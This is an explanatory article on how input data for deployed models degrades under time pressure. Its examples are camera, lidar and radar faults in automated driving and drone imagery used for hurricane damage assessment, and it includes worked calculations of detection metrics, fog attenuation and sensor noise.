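# Data quality degradation at inference time in time-critical applications such as automated driving and disaster response

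## What does it mean for the data a model works on to degrade?

Data quality degradation at inference time is a loss of quality in the data that a trained machine learning model receives in use. Inference means running a trained model on a new input, such as a camera image, to produce an output, such as a list of the pedestrians in the image. If the image is blurred, partly missing or late, the model usually still produces an output. Often this does little harm, because somebody can retake the picture or check it before anything depends on it. There is no time for that when a car is approaching a crossing, or on the morning after a hurricane, when an emergency manager has to decide where to send crews.

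Developers build a model from *development data*, examples that they gather in advance and that people have usually labelled with the right answers. They train the model on one part, use a second to choose between versions of it, and reserve a third for a final test. Etzold, Kosack and colleagues, in *Pollution with Purpose*, for instance, further trained a ready-made object detector on photographs of people and vehicles, using 1,439 images for training, 308 for choosing the best version and 308 for the test. *Inference-time data* is the new data that the model receives afterwards. It has no labels, so nobody can check the output against a right answer at the moment of use. The more this data differs from the development data, the worse the model performs, and Etzold and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to collect development data that covers every kind of input the model may receive.

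### A car and a drone survey

Consider a car whose front camera has to pick up a pedestrian. Light from the street falls on an image sensor, which turns it into a grid of pixels many times a second. A detector, trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians, takes each grid and puts out boxes of its own, each with a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. The usual chain of steps after that, as Zhou, Chen and Sha (2025), in *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe it, is prediction of where each object will move, planning of a path, and control of the steering and brakes. In this design the later steps work from the boxes and never go back to the street, so a pedestrian without a box is absent from the plan as well. (Some newer systems merge the steps into one model. Many cars also carry radar, or lidar,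 a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.)

The drone survey comes from a real deployment. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports the first use of a model to grade building damage from small-drone imagery during federally declared disasters in the United States. The disasters were Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. A drone photographs the affected area, and mapping software stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a map-like image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The team then lays existing building outlines over the image, such as those from Microsoft's Building Footprints. The model assigns a damage class to the pixels, and the software adds up the pixels inside each outline to get one label per building. Emergency managers receive the result as maps, tables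 and counts. The team developed the model with data from ten earlier disasters, in which 130 annotators had labelled 21,716 buildings. Across the two hurricanes, the model labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time, and people inspected every output before it was sent out.

### Fitness for a purpose

The international standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines data quality as the characteristic that "the data meet the organization's data requirements for a specified context". The same data can therefore be good for one task and poor for another. *Data quality* (ISO, 2024), a companion standard on sensor data, gives the example of a start time, which needs far less precision in a calendar than in the control system of a spacecraft engine. The conditions that matter also depend on the task. *Landscape of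 AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024) points out that fog is a safety problem for a driverless train but generally not for a vehicle that stays inside a factory.

Researchers have proposed more than 200 dimensions of data quality, but four are enough here. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) provides the definitions below, which it takes from the ISO standards.

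| Dimension | Meaning | In the car | In the drone survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values match the true state of the thing recorded | A raindrop on the lens smears the pedestrian's outline | Shrinking the image blends a hole in a roof with the tiles around it |
| Completeness | Every expected value is there | The camera drops a frame | A house has no stored outline, so it gets no label |
| Consistency | Data do not contradict each other | The image contains a pedestrian where the lidar data contain empty road | The stored outlines lie beside the houses in the image |
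| Timeliness | Data become available soon enough after the event | The frame reaches the detector after the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb | The imagery reaches the model about a day after the flight |

Improving one dimension of data quality, such as timeliness, can worsen another, such as accuracy. After Hurricane Helene, a field team with a poor wireless connection shrank its image of Dekle Beach, Florida, before sending it, so that emergency managers would have it sooner. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, give the resulting resolution as 25.3 centimetres of ground per pixel, against 1.65 in another survey of the same storm. Each pixel of the coarser image covers as much ground as about 235 pixels of the finer one. The loss of detail was presumably acceptable to people who wanted to look at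 the pictures that day, but it made the image a poor input for the model, and the researchers judged the labels invalid and withheld them.

These dimensions are useful for describing data quality but poorly suited to measuring it in live images. For example, ISO measures one kind of accuracy by dividing the number of accurate values by the number of values that ought to be accurate, but Jung and colleagues object that the standard leaves open how to decide whether a value is accurate. One can compare a customer table with a clean reference, but a car has no such reference for a street image because the true state of the street is what it needs to find out. The standards also come largely from work on stored records. ISO excludes images and video from its sensor standard, and the edition of an older data quality model published by BSI, the British standards body, excludes real-time sensor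 data that nobody retains.

### Two scores

Researchers mostly avoid this problem by measuring how well the model performs its task instead. They take images with known correct answers, degrade them, and record how far the model's score falls. Two scores are especially common.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for a detector like the one in the car. It is based on how well the model's boxes overlap the true ones. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the model's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the left. The two boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area, is 0.67. The model's box counts as a hit if the overlap reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the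 model found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for one class, and mAP, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the mean over all classes.

Etzold and colleagues, like many others, use a stricter version that also averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted box above would pass four of the ten. A fall in this version of mAP can therefore mean that the model missed pedestrians or that it found them but drew their boxes less accurately, which are very different failures for a braking car. Their detector scored a high 0.92 on clean test images, but they had removed the objects marked as difficult from that test set.

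The drone model sorts buildings into classes, a task usually scored with macro F1. Precision and recall are computed for each class as before, and the class's F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If a model labels a hundred houses as intact when ninety are intact and ten are destroyed, it is right for 90% of them. Its F1 is 0.95 for the intact class and 0 for the destroyed class, which gives a macro F1 of 0.47. Macro F1 is a much better guide than the 90% figure to how useful the model would be after a hurricane.

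Manzini and colleagues tested their models on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that they had kept out of training. The best model scored 0.554 over five damage classes, where random guessing scored 0.175. It had clearly learned something that carries over to a new disaster, and it was still far from a model one would leave unsupervised. That score also assumes building outlines in the right place. (It would be a mistake to set 0.554 beside the detector's 0.92. The scores measure different things on different tasks.)

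### Poor records, unfamiliar scenes and attacks

The reason a model failed cannot be determined from a drop in its score alone. A detector may miss both a pedestrian in fog and a lorry lying on its side across a motorway in bright sunshine. It misses the pedestrian because the image has lost contrast, even though the training images included thousands of pedestrians. The image of the lorry is accurate, but few or none of the training images showed a lorry from underneath.

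The two problems need different remedies. Radar may pick up what the camera lost in the fog, and driving more slowly lets the car get close enough to detect the pedestrian. A sharper camera would not help the model recognise the lorry. That requires different training data or a more general way of recognising obstacles. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) gives an industrial example of the second problem. A model learns to detect electric arcs in one switchboard. Engineers then install an identical sensor in another switchboard with different electrical loads. The sensor works perfectly, but nobody can guarantee that the model will still detect the arcs. When the developers chose the training and test data, they also determined the setting in which their test results hold.

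"Degradation" here means only the loss in the record. Fog counts as degradation even though it is in the street and not in the camera, because the task is to find the pedestrian, and for that task fog acts much like a dirty lens. The foggy image and the lorry are both cases of distribution shift, the general term for any statistical difference between development data and inference-time data.

Deliberate attacks differ from natural degradation such as fog because an attacker searches for changes that make the model fail, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. Performance in fog therefore gives little idea of how a model would hold up against an attacker. Etzold and colleagues list resilience to noise, performance across varied datasets and resistance to attack as separate demands on a robust system.

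A model can also face a poor record and an unfamiliar scene at the same time. In November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked the left lane. According to Energy Capital HTX's *eyes on the road*, two people from a Toyota had stopped and were on the road helping to direct traffic when a Tesla Model Y hit their car and killed one of them, 71-year-old Johna Story. The Tesla was running Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that the driver has to supervise. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* attributes the earlier collision to blinding sun glare, and the sun was also in the Tesla driver's eyes, so it was very probably in the car's cameras too.

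The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, treats the crash as a visibility case, one of nine incidents in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). This is reasonable, because the system relies on cameras alone and all nine incidents involved poor visibility. But a person on foot directing traffic on an interstate is also rare in driving data, and it is hard to tell how the same software would have responded to her on an overcast day.

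### Deadlines of milliseconds, seconds and hours

An application is time-critical if a correct output loses its value after a deadline. The length of the deadline largely determines what anyone can do about a bad input.

In industrial fault detection, Heyn puts the time limit at a few milliseconds, so sending the readings to a separate computer might take too long. The car's detector has slightly more time, but even a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres, is far too short for a person to look at the frame. The next frame arrives almost immediately but shows the same fog.

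If a few seconds are available, a system can hand control to a driver, provided that it gives the warning early enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system often did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. At motorway speed, a car travels about 30 metres during each second of delay.

The drone survey has a deadline of hours. Decision makers normally inspect drone imagery at least a day after the flight, because transmission is slow and people have to sleep. Manzini and colleagues argue that running the model in the field could bring decisions forward by at least one day, though they call this theoretical and have not yet measured the effect on a response. A deadline of hours leaves time for a person to check the output and discard it, as happened with Dekle Beach. It also leaves time to move misplaced building outlines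 by hand, but every such repair delays the labels. Etzold and colleagues claim, without measuring it, that the deadline itself makes the data worse by limiting the time for collecting and processing them.

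## Why does a deadline make live data worse than training data?

Etzold and colleagues make their claim about the lack of time for collection and processing in a single sentence and cite no source for it. Their own experiment blurs photographs artificially and involves no deadline. The claim is plausible, but it may hold for only some kinds of data.

One way to test whether a deadline makes live data worse than training data is to look at what people do to development data when nobody is waiting for the result. If that work takes time, removes defects and has no equivalent for live data, the claim has some support.

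### From a recording to a dataset

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in making a driving dataset, from planning the routes, through selecting and labelling scenes, to checking the labels. Disaster datasets go through similar steps.

| Step | What a dataset team does | What a live system does | Defect that stays in |
|---|---|---|---|
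| Collection | Plans the routes and can drive them again | Records what is in front of it, once | Glare, blur, a blocked view |
| Selection | Keeps a small share of the recordings | Works on every frame that arrives | Dirty lenses, bad exposure |
| Synchronisation and alignment | Measures the offset between sources afterwards and corrects it | Relies on the alignment it already has | Building outlines beside the houses |
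| Cleaning | Repairs or drops a faulty stretch, with the frames before and after it at hand | Has only the frames before it | Gaps and jumps in an object's path |
| Labelling | Lets people or large models take their time | Has only the output of its own model | Objects missed or misplaced |
| Review | Asks experts to check a sample and correct it | Has a person check in a disaster, and nobody in a moving car | Errors that pass into the decision |

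Selection removes most of the material. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes*, a widely used driving dataset, in Boston and Singapore with two electric cars, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar. They picked 15 hours of driving by hand from a larger body of recordings, then picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from those hours, about five and a half hours in all.

The scenes in nuScenes, though, were chosen because they were interesting, not because they were clean. They include dense traffic, construction sites, ambulances, animals and jaywalkers. The dataset also deliberately covers bad conditions, with rain in 19.4% of the labelled frames and night in 11.6%, so it is probably harder than an ordinary day's driving. *Argoverse 2* (2023), a dataset for predicting how road users will move, also scored its recordings for "interestingness". But it kept only 11-second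 stretches in which at least one promising object stayed in view throughout, and it scores predictions only for such objects. A car in use also has to predict the movements of a cyclist who came out from behind a lorry half a second ago.

Other teams do select their training data for quality. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a simulator that generates camera video for testing and training the company's driving software. Its developers exclude recordings with flicker, coloured stripes, strong colour casts, overexposure, or dirt on the lens. To avoid discarding bad-weather recordings by mistake, they compare each camera with the others on the car, since fog dims several views together while dirt usually spoils one. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes another simulator, whose developers discard sequences in which the car's recorded position jumps or the labels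 are uncertain, and clips with visual faults such as colour fringes. Simulator developers have a particular reason to be strict, because their model would learn to reproduce the faults. A team training a detector may well be more lenient.

It is rarely easy to find out how much data such checks remove. In *DriveMotion* (2026), a dataset of drivers' body movements, they removed 54 of 1,395 recorded routes, or about 4%. That is a small share, but a live system would have had to work on those routes too.

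The best-known disaster dataset, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), contains satellite images from before and after 19 disasters. Its creators chose 11 of 19 events for which a satellite company had released images, then added eight others. Only a small part of the imagery contained any damage, so they searched all of it by hand for usable areas. Annotators then outlined each building in the earlier image. They skipped any building that cloud, haze or trees hid too much for an accurate outline, and the annotators who graded the damage were told to ignore it. The nuScenes team similarly labelled only objects that at least one lidar or radar point had hit. Both rules are sensible because annotators can't label what they can't see, but they remove some of the hardest objects from the test, including houses under cloud that an emergency manager still needs to know about.

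Alignment is a mixed case. In nuScenes, each camera takes its picture at the moment the rotating lidar sweeps past the centre of its view, so the two sensors record nearly the same instant. A car in use can do exactly the same, and the deadline costs it nothing here. The xBD team had a problem that did take time to fix. Its outlines came from the earlier image, and in the later one, taken from a slightly different angle, they lay consistently to one side of the buildings. The team sampled image tiles, measured the average distance between outline and wall, and shifted all the later images of that disaster accordingly. (Errors remained even so. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), which builds on xBD, reports that its images are still not placed correctly on the map.)

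### Labelling with hindsight

The clearest evidence comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. A motion forecasting model predicts where nearby road users will go from their recent *tracks*, which are positions that other software has worked out from the sensor data. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) produced the tracks for more than 570 hours of driving with an "offboard" system, which runs in a data centre after the drive.

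This system can use much larger models than the software in the car, and it can use later frames to correct earlier ones. It detects objects in each lidar frame, links them into tracks, and then corrects the boxes in each track using all of its frames. If a parked van briefly hides half of a pedestrian, the system can repair that box using her size and direction from later frames, but the car has to place the box before those frames exist.

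Ettinger and colleagues compared the two approaches on five recordings that people had labelled several times. The offboard boxes were about as close to the reference labels as the human labellers' boxes were. Boxes from an ordinary detector of the kind that could run in a car, linked by the same tracking software, had a significantly higher average distance error. Both approaches used the same scenes and lidar data, so this comparison is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how much a deadline reduces accuracy. However, five recordings is a small sample, and the detector was a published research model, not the software in Waymo's cars.

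Tracking errors can make motion predictions worse. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports a test in which researchers replaced a dataset's correct tracks with the output of a real tracker. In crowded scenes, the tracker sometimes swapped two people's identities, attaching one person's past movements to the other, and the predictions got worse. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review of the field, models trained on curated tracks often perform poorly on the tracks they get in a real car.

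Review also takes time. After several rounds of grading, the xBD team had experts from NASA, the US disaster agency FEMA and the California Air National Guard review random samples. They found 2–3% of the labels wrong and corrected them.

### A fifth of the light

So far the missing time has been time for processing. Collection can be too short as well, even within a single image. A camera gathers light for a set period, the exposure, and anything that moves during the exposure leaves a smear. The front camera used for nuScenes spreads a view of 70 degrees over 1,600 pixels. A car that crosses at 50 kilometres an hour, 16 metres ahead of it, moves over the image at about 1,000 pixels per second. In an exposure of 10 milliseconds it smears over 10 pixels, and in 2 milliseconds over 2. (A pedestrian walking across at the same distance would smear over about 1 pixel in the longer exposure.)

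The shorter exposure gives a sharper image of the car, but the sensor gets a fifth of the light. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects *N* on average, the count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is then *N*/√*N* = √*N*. A fifth of the light therefore lowers the ratio by a factor of √5, or roughly 2.2, for example from 100 with 10,000 photons to about 45 with 2,000.

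This holds where photon noise dominates, as it usually does in daylight. At night, the fixed noise of the camera's electronics can exceed photon noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio then falls by up to the full factor of five. Brightening the picture afterwards does not improve the ratio, because it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

With more time, a system can avoid the choice by combining several short exposures. Five exposures of 2 milliseconds contain as much light as one of 10, and software that aligns and averages them can recover the factor of 2.2 without the long smear. At the 12 frames per second of the nuScenes cameras, five frames span a third of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 4.6 metres. A live system does not have to wait that long if it keeps its old frames, and the nuScenes rules allow a detector half a second of past data. But the system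 most needs to see a child who has just stepped out from between two parked cars, and it has no useful old frames of her.

A dataset team can simply discard poor recordings. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), another driving simulator, excludes recordings with failed exposures and, to limit motion blur, every clip in which the car's average speed exceeds 45 kilometres an hour. Cars may legally drive faster than that in German towns, so a live system there has to handle the kind of footage this filter removes.

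### When the emergency spoils the data

Urgency and bad data can also have a common cause. A hurricane creates the need for a damage map, but its clouds hide the damage from satellites and its wind keeps drones on the ground. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, point out that nobody knows in advance which kind of image will be available after a disaster, or whether an earlier image of the same place will exist. Research datasets often rely on sharp optical images from both before and after the disaster. Satellite radar works through cloud and at night, but its images are grainy and distorted. Gupta and colleagues note that analysts sometimes have to use radar when haze covers the optical image. For some events, there is no radar image either.

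The conditions that make a fast response necessary can also degrade the data it depends on. An earthquake can cut the power to street cameras and mobile phone masts in the district where people are trapped. Rain on a motorway is a more common example. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023), in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, calculate that a car at 130 kilometres an hour needs about 93 metres to stop if it brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, a cautious value for a dry road. If a wet surface reduced the braking to 5 metres per second squared, the distance would be about 130 metres. The car would then have to detect a stationary lorry almost 40 metres earlier, through spray that shortens its view. Sun glare probably had both effects in the Arizona crash of 2023.

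All of this could happen even if the deadline had no effect on the data. A storm would make images from an emergency worse than images from quiet days even if the responders had a month to decide. To isolate the deadline's effect, one has to imagine the same storm without the deadline.

When cloud hides a town, waiting would often help, because the European Sentinel-2 satellites pass over a given place about every five days and a later image may well be clear. The dataset that pairs Sentinel images with xBD uses pre-disaster images from a wide range of dates to keep cloud to a minimum. The range for post-disaster images had to be much narrower, because a flood is visible for only a few days. Even without a deadline, then, the water may drain away before the sky is clear enough to map it.

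### Fog does not know about the deadline

A camera in fog records the same grey image whether a car has to act on it within a tenth of a second or a researcher will open the file next month. Mud on a lens also has the same effect in both cases, and the smear in the exposure example depends on how fast things move, not on the deadline. The sentence by Etzold and colleagues is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete, as an account of where these defects come from.

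A researcher who finds a defective recording in the training data can leave it out, look for a clearer recording of the same street, or ask someone who knows the junction what a grey shape is. An automated car has no time for these remedies, although the deadline did not cause the defect. A faster computer therefore cannot recover a pedestrian whom the camera did not record. In fog, extra time helps only if the system uses it to collect new data.

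A harder objection is that development data is not very clean either. Diviš and colleagues checked six well-known driving datasets and found heavily overlapping bounding boxes and boxes whose size did not match the object's distance. Three of the six contained no labelled vehicle beyond the 93 metres that a car needs to stop from motorway speed. Cioppa and colleagues consider hand-made damage labels not entirely reliable, partly because the class "possibly damaged" leaves much to interpretation. Ettinger and colleagues, arguing for their own dataset, say that most others of its kind provide the tracks that the car's software produced during the drive, errors included.

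These flaws do not all weaken the claim equally. A wrong label on a sharp image teaches the model a wrong answer but does not prepare it for a blurred image. A lack of distant vehicles is a gap in the scenes covered, not a loss of recording quality. The noisy tracks weaken the claim more, because a forecasting model receives them as input. Training on them exposes the model to the kind of errors it will receive on the road, so the difference between its development data and inference-time data may be small. Waymo's cleaner tracks widen that difference, though they serve the reasonable aim of letting researchers study how people move without sensor noise.

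Companies can also train on recordings from their customers' cars. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla's system had taken in more than 9 billion miles of driving by early 2026. They describe a loop in which software flags the model's errors, people or other models relabel those cases, and the company retrains the model and sends it back to the cars. The recordings come from the same cameras that supply the live data, with the same dirt on them. If a company trained on a random sample of these recordings, its development data would be about as degraded as its inference-time data, and the selection argument would not hold.

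But the sample is usually not random. XPeng had four times as many candidate recordings for its new simulator as for the previous version but used only twice as many, so the share it kept fell by half. The company lists stricter selection as one benefit of the larger pool. Some of that selection is for variety rather than quality, and selection for a detector may differ from selection for a simulator. Still, the example suggests that a large fleet does not by itself make training data resemble live data, because a company with more recordings can be more selective.

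### Worse, or only different?

In weather forecasting, unlike in driving, the deadline directly determines which data a model gets. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. Its preliminary version appears about five days late and its final version after two to three months (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*). A model making a forecast today therefore has to start from other data.

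ERA5 also benefits from hindsight. *HealDA* (2026) explains that ERA5's estimate for a given moment uses observations made up to three hours later, or up to nine hours later for 00:00 and 12:00 UTC. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard test for weather-forecasting models, also describes this longer window as an advantage over the data that live forecasts start from.

Seo and colleagues ran four AI models from the same 24 dates in 2023 and changed only the source of the starting data. They used ERA5, the live analysis of the American Global Forecast System, and, where available, the output of HealDA, an AI system that estimates the current weather from observations. Forecasts generally had larger errors when they started from either alternative than when they started from ERA5. Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to compatibility, since the models were trained on ERA5 and fitted to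 its peculiarities, and they do not conclude that ERA5 is more accurate. Scoring every forecast against ERA5 probably also added to the difference.

Hindsight cannot explain the whole difference either. HealDA included one comparison at hours when both sources had the same three hours of later observations. The forecasts from HealDA were still about as good as if they had started from an 18-hour-old forecast. Seo and colleagues adjusted the live starting data until short forecasts from it fitted real observations, and most of the short-range loss disappeared without any change to the models. However, their main experiment used observations from up to six hours after the forecast's starting time, so a forecaster would also have had to wait to make this adjustment.

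A deadline can therefore cause errors even when the live data is good, because that data differs from what the model was trained on. The live weather analysis is high quality by any ordinary standard, but the model makes errors with it because it was trained on data that is never available in time.

How much a deadline worsens live data depends on the kind of data. A deadline lowers the quality of data that a system has to compute, such as tracks, because it rules out large models and later frames. It also lowered the quality of the Dekle Beach image, which the field team shrank to save time, at the expense of detail. Defects in sensor recordings mostly come from weather, motion or dirt, and the deadline prevents people from waiting them out, repairing them or discarding the recording. This does the most harm when a remedy exists but takes longer than the deadline allows, and the developers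 used that remedy to prepare their training data. If a model was trained on unfiltered video from the same cars, images from a dirty lens would differ little from its training data, however short the deadline.

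## What goes wrong with the data from a vehicle's sensors?

Some defects remove information about the street, and others only change it. If a camera gives everything a blue tint, software can correct the colours once the tint is known. If the low sun has turned part of the image pure white, no software can determine from that image whether a pedestrian stood there, and the car needs another image or another sensor. Many defects are correctable at first but remove information as they get worse.

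*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies camera, lidar and radar faults by cause, including worn parts, weather, misalignment and software errors. It also provides 94 software routines that imitate these faults in recorded data. The catalogue is a good guide to which faults can occur, but it contains no figures for how often they occur on the road.

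The most useful recent measurements come from two studies. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) tested real sensors with treated plastic plates in front of them, and *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) recorded lidar data in fog from a stage fog machine. Neither study used natural fog or real road dirt. The results measure how strongly a sensor reacts to a known disturbance, but the degradation on an ordinary winter drive may be milder or worse.

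### Cameras

A camera pixel collects light during the exposure and outputs a brightness value, say from 0 to 255. Once the pixel is full, more light no longer raises the value. A white lorry and the bright sky behind it may then both read 255, and the edge between them can't be recovered from the image. The detector receives a smooth white area that looks much like empty sky. Many car cameras combine short and long exposures to cover a wider range of brightness, but the sun near the horizon can still exceed it. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which brightens parts of the image far from the sun. Where the pixels in those parts are not full, edges lose contrast but remain in the image.

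At night, a camera receives too little light. With only 100 photons in a pixel, photon noise is 10% of the signal. If a pedestrian's coat is 10% brighter than the road behind it, the difference in a single pixel is no larger than the noise. A model can still detect a pedestrian who covers thousands of pixels, because the noise partly averages out, but it may miss a distant one. The camera's processor usually smooths the noise away, which permanently removes some fine detail. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five ready-made detectors on stop signs, mostly in a driving simulator. Dim light, whether from fog or a low sun, degraded the detectors' performance most.

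Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so a speck of mud appears as a soft dark patch, and a thin film reduces contrast without hiding the scene. Thick mud hides whatever is behind it until somebody cleans the lens or the car's movement brings the hidden object out from behind the patch. A raindrop acts as a small extra lens and mixes light from different parts of the street. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset with artificial lens dirt, describes how mud splashes and dust build up during a drive and gradually cover more of the view. It is also difficult to mark where the dirt begins, and Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found imprecise labels in WoodScape, a dataset used to train models that look for dirt on car cameras.

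Stowe and colleagues tested how much such coatings matter. They mounted the sensors on a car, slid the plates in front of them, and drove behind, towards and past a second car on a test track. Satellite receivers in both cars provided the true distance. With most plates, including sandblasted ones, a commercial car camera detected the other car from as far away as before. With shellac, a varnish, it did not detect the car at all in three of the four driving manoeuvres, even through the thinnest coating. The likely reason is that shellac distorts the light more than the other coatings do, so an image can be bright enough and still be useless. (One large car on an otherwise empty track is an easy target. A child between parked cars might well have disappeared behind the sandblasted plates too.)

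Lossy compression degrades data after the sensor has captured it. Video takes up a lot of space, so developers often shrink it with methods such as JPEG. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and permanently discards much of the finest detail. Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, compressed 2,126 street images from KITTI, an older driving dataset. The files shrank to about a sixth of their original size at a quality setting of 90 and to about a sixtieth at a setting of 5.

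All the compression settings changed what a detector found, with the largest changes for small objects. This makes sense, because a pedestrian half a metre wide and 80 metres away is only about 7 pixels across in the front camera of nuScenes, less than the width of one compression block. The test compared the detector's output on compressed images with its output on the originals, so a change was not always an error. Compression matters more for recordings and for video sent to a remote operator than for a detector that gets its images straight from the camera.

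### Fog in an image

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own. The droplets scatter some of the object's light out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight from all around into it. For even fog in daylight, a standard formula for the brightness of a pixel is:

observed = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here *scene* is the brightness the object would have in clear air, *airlight* is the brightness of the fog itself, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, which falls as the distance *d* and β, a measure of fog density, increase.

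Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which *t* has fallen to 5%. At a visibility of 100 metres, exp(−100β) is therefore 0.05, which makes β about 0.03 per metre. For an object 50 metres away, *t* is exp(−1.5), or 0.22. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40, the wall just behind her 120, and the fog 200. In the image, the coat has a brightness of 164 and the wall 182. The fog has reduced the difference between them from 80 to 18, or 22% of its original value.

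Software can in principle undo this change by subtracting the airlight and dividing by *t*. But dividing by 0.22 also makes the noise 4.5 times larger, and a single camera does not measure distance, which *t* depends on. Real fog also drifts in patches, so one value of β rarely fits the whole image.

Only 4 of the 80 brightness steps of contrast between the coat and the wall remain at 100 metres, and less than one remains at 150. A camera that records brightness in whole steps may then store the same number for both, and no later processing can recover the pedestrian from that image. Finer steps would extend the camera's range, but only to the distance where noise hides the difference.

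### Lidar

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a lidar pulse that returns after 133 nanoseconds has travelled 40 metres, to a surface 20 metres away and back. The sensor sends pulses in many directions and turns the reflections into a point cloud. It works in the dark because it emits its own light.

Fog affects lidar more than it affects a camera because lidar's light crosses the fog twice. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models the received power as proportional to exp(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α plays the same role as β. If α is also 0.03 per metre, an object 50 metres away returns exp(−3), or about 5%, of the light it would return in clear air. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, also reports that fog and smoke affect lidar more than the other sensors.

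The droplets also reflect some light straight back to the sensor. This false echo tends to come from droplets close to the sensor, where the pulse has lost little of its power. If it is stronger than the echo from a car further ahead, the lidar may send the model a false obstacle in mid-air and no point at the car.

Part of this loss happens inside the lidar. A typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest peaks in the returning light, but Ikeda and colleagues used a sensor that let them keep the whole signal. They placed one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from the sensor in a car park, blew fog between the sensor and the cars, and recorded 7,527 frames.

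In the hardest recordings, the cars returned less than 40% of their usual light. The car's echo was the strongest peak in only 11.6% of the directions where the lidar was aimed at a car, and among the three strongest in 34.9%. In the easiest recordings, it was among the three strongest in 87.1%. An ordinary lidar permanently loses the remaining echoes, although some of them may still exist in the raw signal. It is unclear how many, because Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published any attempt to recover them. Where a car left no peak in the fog, they took its position from a recording without fog.

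Lidar also loses points in clear air. A matt black car reflects little laser light, and its echo may be too weak to register. On a wet road, the film of water absorbs part of the pulse and reflects much of the rest forwards, away from the sensor. The model then receives a point cloud with holes in it. These holes are ambiguous because open sky returns no echo either, and no processing of that single scan can recover the missing surface. Driving closer may help because the echo gets stronger.

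Damage to the window in front of the sensor can have a much larger effect. In the tests by Stowe and colleagues, a 128-beam lidar received 2,050 points from the car 13 metres ahead, but only 62 through a plate heavily sandblasted to imitate years of pitting and scratches. A thick layer of sealant, imitating tree sap, had a smaller effect on another lidar, reducing its count from 666 points to 425.

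The smaller differences in these tests are hard to interpret. In a second comparison at about the same distance, the second lidar received only 495 points without any plate, and a medium layer of sealant left more points than a thin one. That kind of variation is much too small to explain the drop from 2,050 points to 62.

### Radar

Radar measures distance with radio waves, and it measures speed from the change in the echo's frequency. Many car radars work at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are at least a hundred times smaller, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. For this reason, *FogDrive* adds fog to its camera and lidar data but leaves its radar data unchanged.

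The disadvantage of a long wavelength is coarse resolution. The narrowest beam that an antenna can form has an angle, in radians, of roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 8 centimetres wide, that is 4/80 = 0.05, or about 3 degrees. At 50 metres the beam is 2.5 metres wide, and a pedestrian standing next to a parked car may merge with it into a single echo. The lidar whose data Possenti and colleagues used has a horizontal resolution of 0.2 degrees, or 17 centimetres at the same distance. Radar data therefore lack detail in any weather, and processing cannot restore most of it. (If the pedestrian starts walking, the radar may be able to separate her from the car by her speed.)

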